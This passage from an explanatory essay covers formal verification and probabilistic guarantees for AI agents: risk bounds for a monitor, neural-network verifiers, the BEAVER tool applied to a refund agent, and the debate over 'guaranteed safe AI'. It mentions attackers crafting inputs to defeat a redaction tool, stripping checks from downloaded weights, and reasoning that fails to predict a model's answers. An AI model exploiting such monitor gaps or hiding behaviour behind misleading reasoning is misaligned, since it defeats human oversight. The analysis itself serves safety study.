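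The bound becomes less useful in long runs. If the agent combines 20 files that each have a 5% chance of containing sensitive data, the worst-case risk is 20 × 5%, or 100%, although it would be 64% if the risks were independent. The monitor then has to refuse unless someone supplies information about how the risks are related.

The probabilities also have to remain accurate when someone attacks the system. An engineer can estimate the redaction tool's failure rate by testing it. If the tool makes no mistakes on 300 documents, its failure rate on similar documents is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But a customer who writes her own document can look for a layout that the tool misses. The method assumes that attackers can't affect failure rates, so it is better suited to accidents than to attacks. A small permitted risk also adds up over many messages. If the shop sends 200 outside messages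 a day, each with a 1% risk of a leak, it should expect two leaks a day.

### How far proofs about neural networks reach

Researchers can also try to prove properties of the network itself. A typical verifier takes a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to show that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. For a network that recognizes broken lamps, a verifier could try to show that the answer stays the same when each pixel of a certain photo changes by up to 1%.

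One method passes ranges of values through the network. Its conclusions are always correct, but it may fail to prove a true property. Suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) in two places and subtracts one result from the other, so the output is always 0. For *x* between 0 and 1, the method bounds each result between 0 and 1, which gives only a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. Complete methods avoid this by treating the on and off states of each ReLU unit as separate cases, but *n* units can require 2^*n* cases.

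The specification in the lamp example is exact because it compares the network with its own answer on one photo, whether or not that answer is right. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, existing verifiers also assume that a network returns a fixed output for each input, whereas a language model generates its reply by random sampling, one token at a time.

Their own tool, BEAVER, calculates bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt satisfies a property. It explores a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and runs a checking program on each complete reply. Suppose the property is that the refund agent proposes no refund above $100, and BEAVER has found these replies to one customer's message:

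| Reply | Probability | Satisfies the property? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | 0.60 | Yes |
| Refund of $60 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Refund of $300 | 0.12 | No |
| Everything not yet explored | 0.03 | Unknown |

The probability of satisfying the property is at least 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. It is at most 0.88, the value if all the unexplored replies were acceptable. The bounds hold whenever the search stops, and further searching can only narrow them. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of detail, no other order of exploration needs fewer calls to the model.

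The evaluation of BEAVER covered five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. A prompt counted as risky if the model's probability of an acceptable reply was below 90%. In the test on insecure code, BEAVER left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts unclassified, depending on the model. On toxic language, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that samples replies, with fewer calls to the model. It took about two minutes per prompt.

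Replies in these tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long. That may be enough for a single refund proposal, but not for an hour of work in which each tool result changes the next prompt. The number of possible replies grows quickly with length. The guarantee also covers only the prompts tested, and customers can write others.

A more basic limitation for the shop is that the checking program must be deterministic and read only the reply. If such a program can recognize a bad refund, the policy engine can run it before the payment and refuse the refund. The manager would then use BEAVER mainly to learn how often to expect refusals. BEAVER is more useful to people who release a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the checks around the model.

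BEAVER also tested whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues took reasoning from two models in which the drafted code passed the security check, then calculated the risk of the answer that followed. The answer was risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. The test used only ten prompts, but it is a reason not to rely on the reasoning stored in a journal to predict what the agent would do next.

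A more ambitious approach is to extract an algorithm from the network and verify that. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add. An automated method turned the learned algorithm into Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof covers the extracted code, so the safe course is to run that code instead of the network. This works for addition because everybody agrees on the right answer.

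### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs to powerful AI systems and their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

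The refund agent has small versions of all three: a transition system with a few variables, four rules, and a proof by induction. Whether the same approach can make much more capable systems safe depends on several disputed premises.

Critics dispute that a world model can be accurate enough to predict what a system will cause. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, they say, and nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk published by FAR.AI, argues that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of our RNA does.

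Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model only has to cover the effects relevant to the specification. Where details are unknown, it can conservatively include more outcomes than can really occur. This works for the refund agent, whose model can leave out everything about the customer except her order and approvals. It works less well when so little is known that almost any outcome might be possible. If a model of human biology can't exclude harm from any new molecule, the verifier has to reject them all, just as the worst-case bound reached 100% for the 20 files.

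Dalrymple and colleagues' approach assumes that somebody can state the harm exactly. It can represent uncertainty about what people want by using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, but each specification still has to be precise enough for a verifier to use. "Do not pay out more than $500" is precise enough, but "Do not treat customers unfairly" isn't, and a distribution over ten inadequate definitions of fairness may still omit the case that matters. This assumption seems to me the weakest for systems that make open-ended decisions, because better solvers and faster proofs don't help with it.

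Advocates of formal verification assume that writing the proofs is practical. Critics point out that engineers have known about formal methods for decades and still use them sparingly. Chip designers, for instance, verify small blocks such as arithmetic units but rely on random tests for whole designs. Advocates accept this as evidence of difficulty, but reply that AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics and that stronger adversaries will make proofs more valuable. Moon and Varshney treat the labour of writing proofs as the bottleneck that Dalrymple and colleagues identified, and try to remove it with an automated pipeline for PocketFlow. The pipeline's success supports the advocates' assumption, but only for a very small framework.

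*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) tested whether the guarantees of machine-checked proofs held for three running systems, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols.

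Both sides can use this result. The proofs did what they claimed, since the bugs lay outside the verified code. But some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results, and a correct protocol doesn't help users whose server has crashed. The refund agent has the same kind of connecting code in its parser and its link to the payment service, so the shop should concentrate its tests there. For a system that acts in the physical world, the corresponding connection is between the world model and the world, which nobody can inspect the way they can inspect a few hundred lines of code.

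Replacing generally capable AI with verified tools would work only if developers accepted the restrictions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. It argues that verified tools meant to take the place of generally capable AI will lose to it in competition. *Provably Safe AI* would address this by making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, which it compares to the rules for selling drugs.

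The comparison with drug approval supports a weaker requirement than formal proof. Drug regulators rely on trials with samples of patients, not on proof that a drug is safe for everyone who might take it. A law modelled on drug approval could therefore accept statistical evidence from tests, which is easier to produce for a language model than formal proof but also easier for an adversary to get around.
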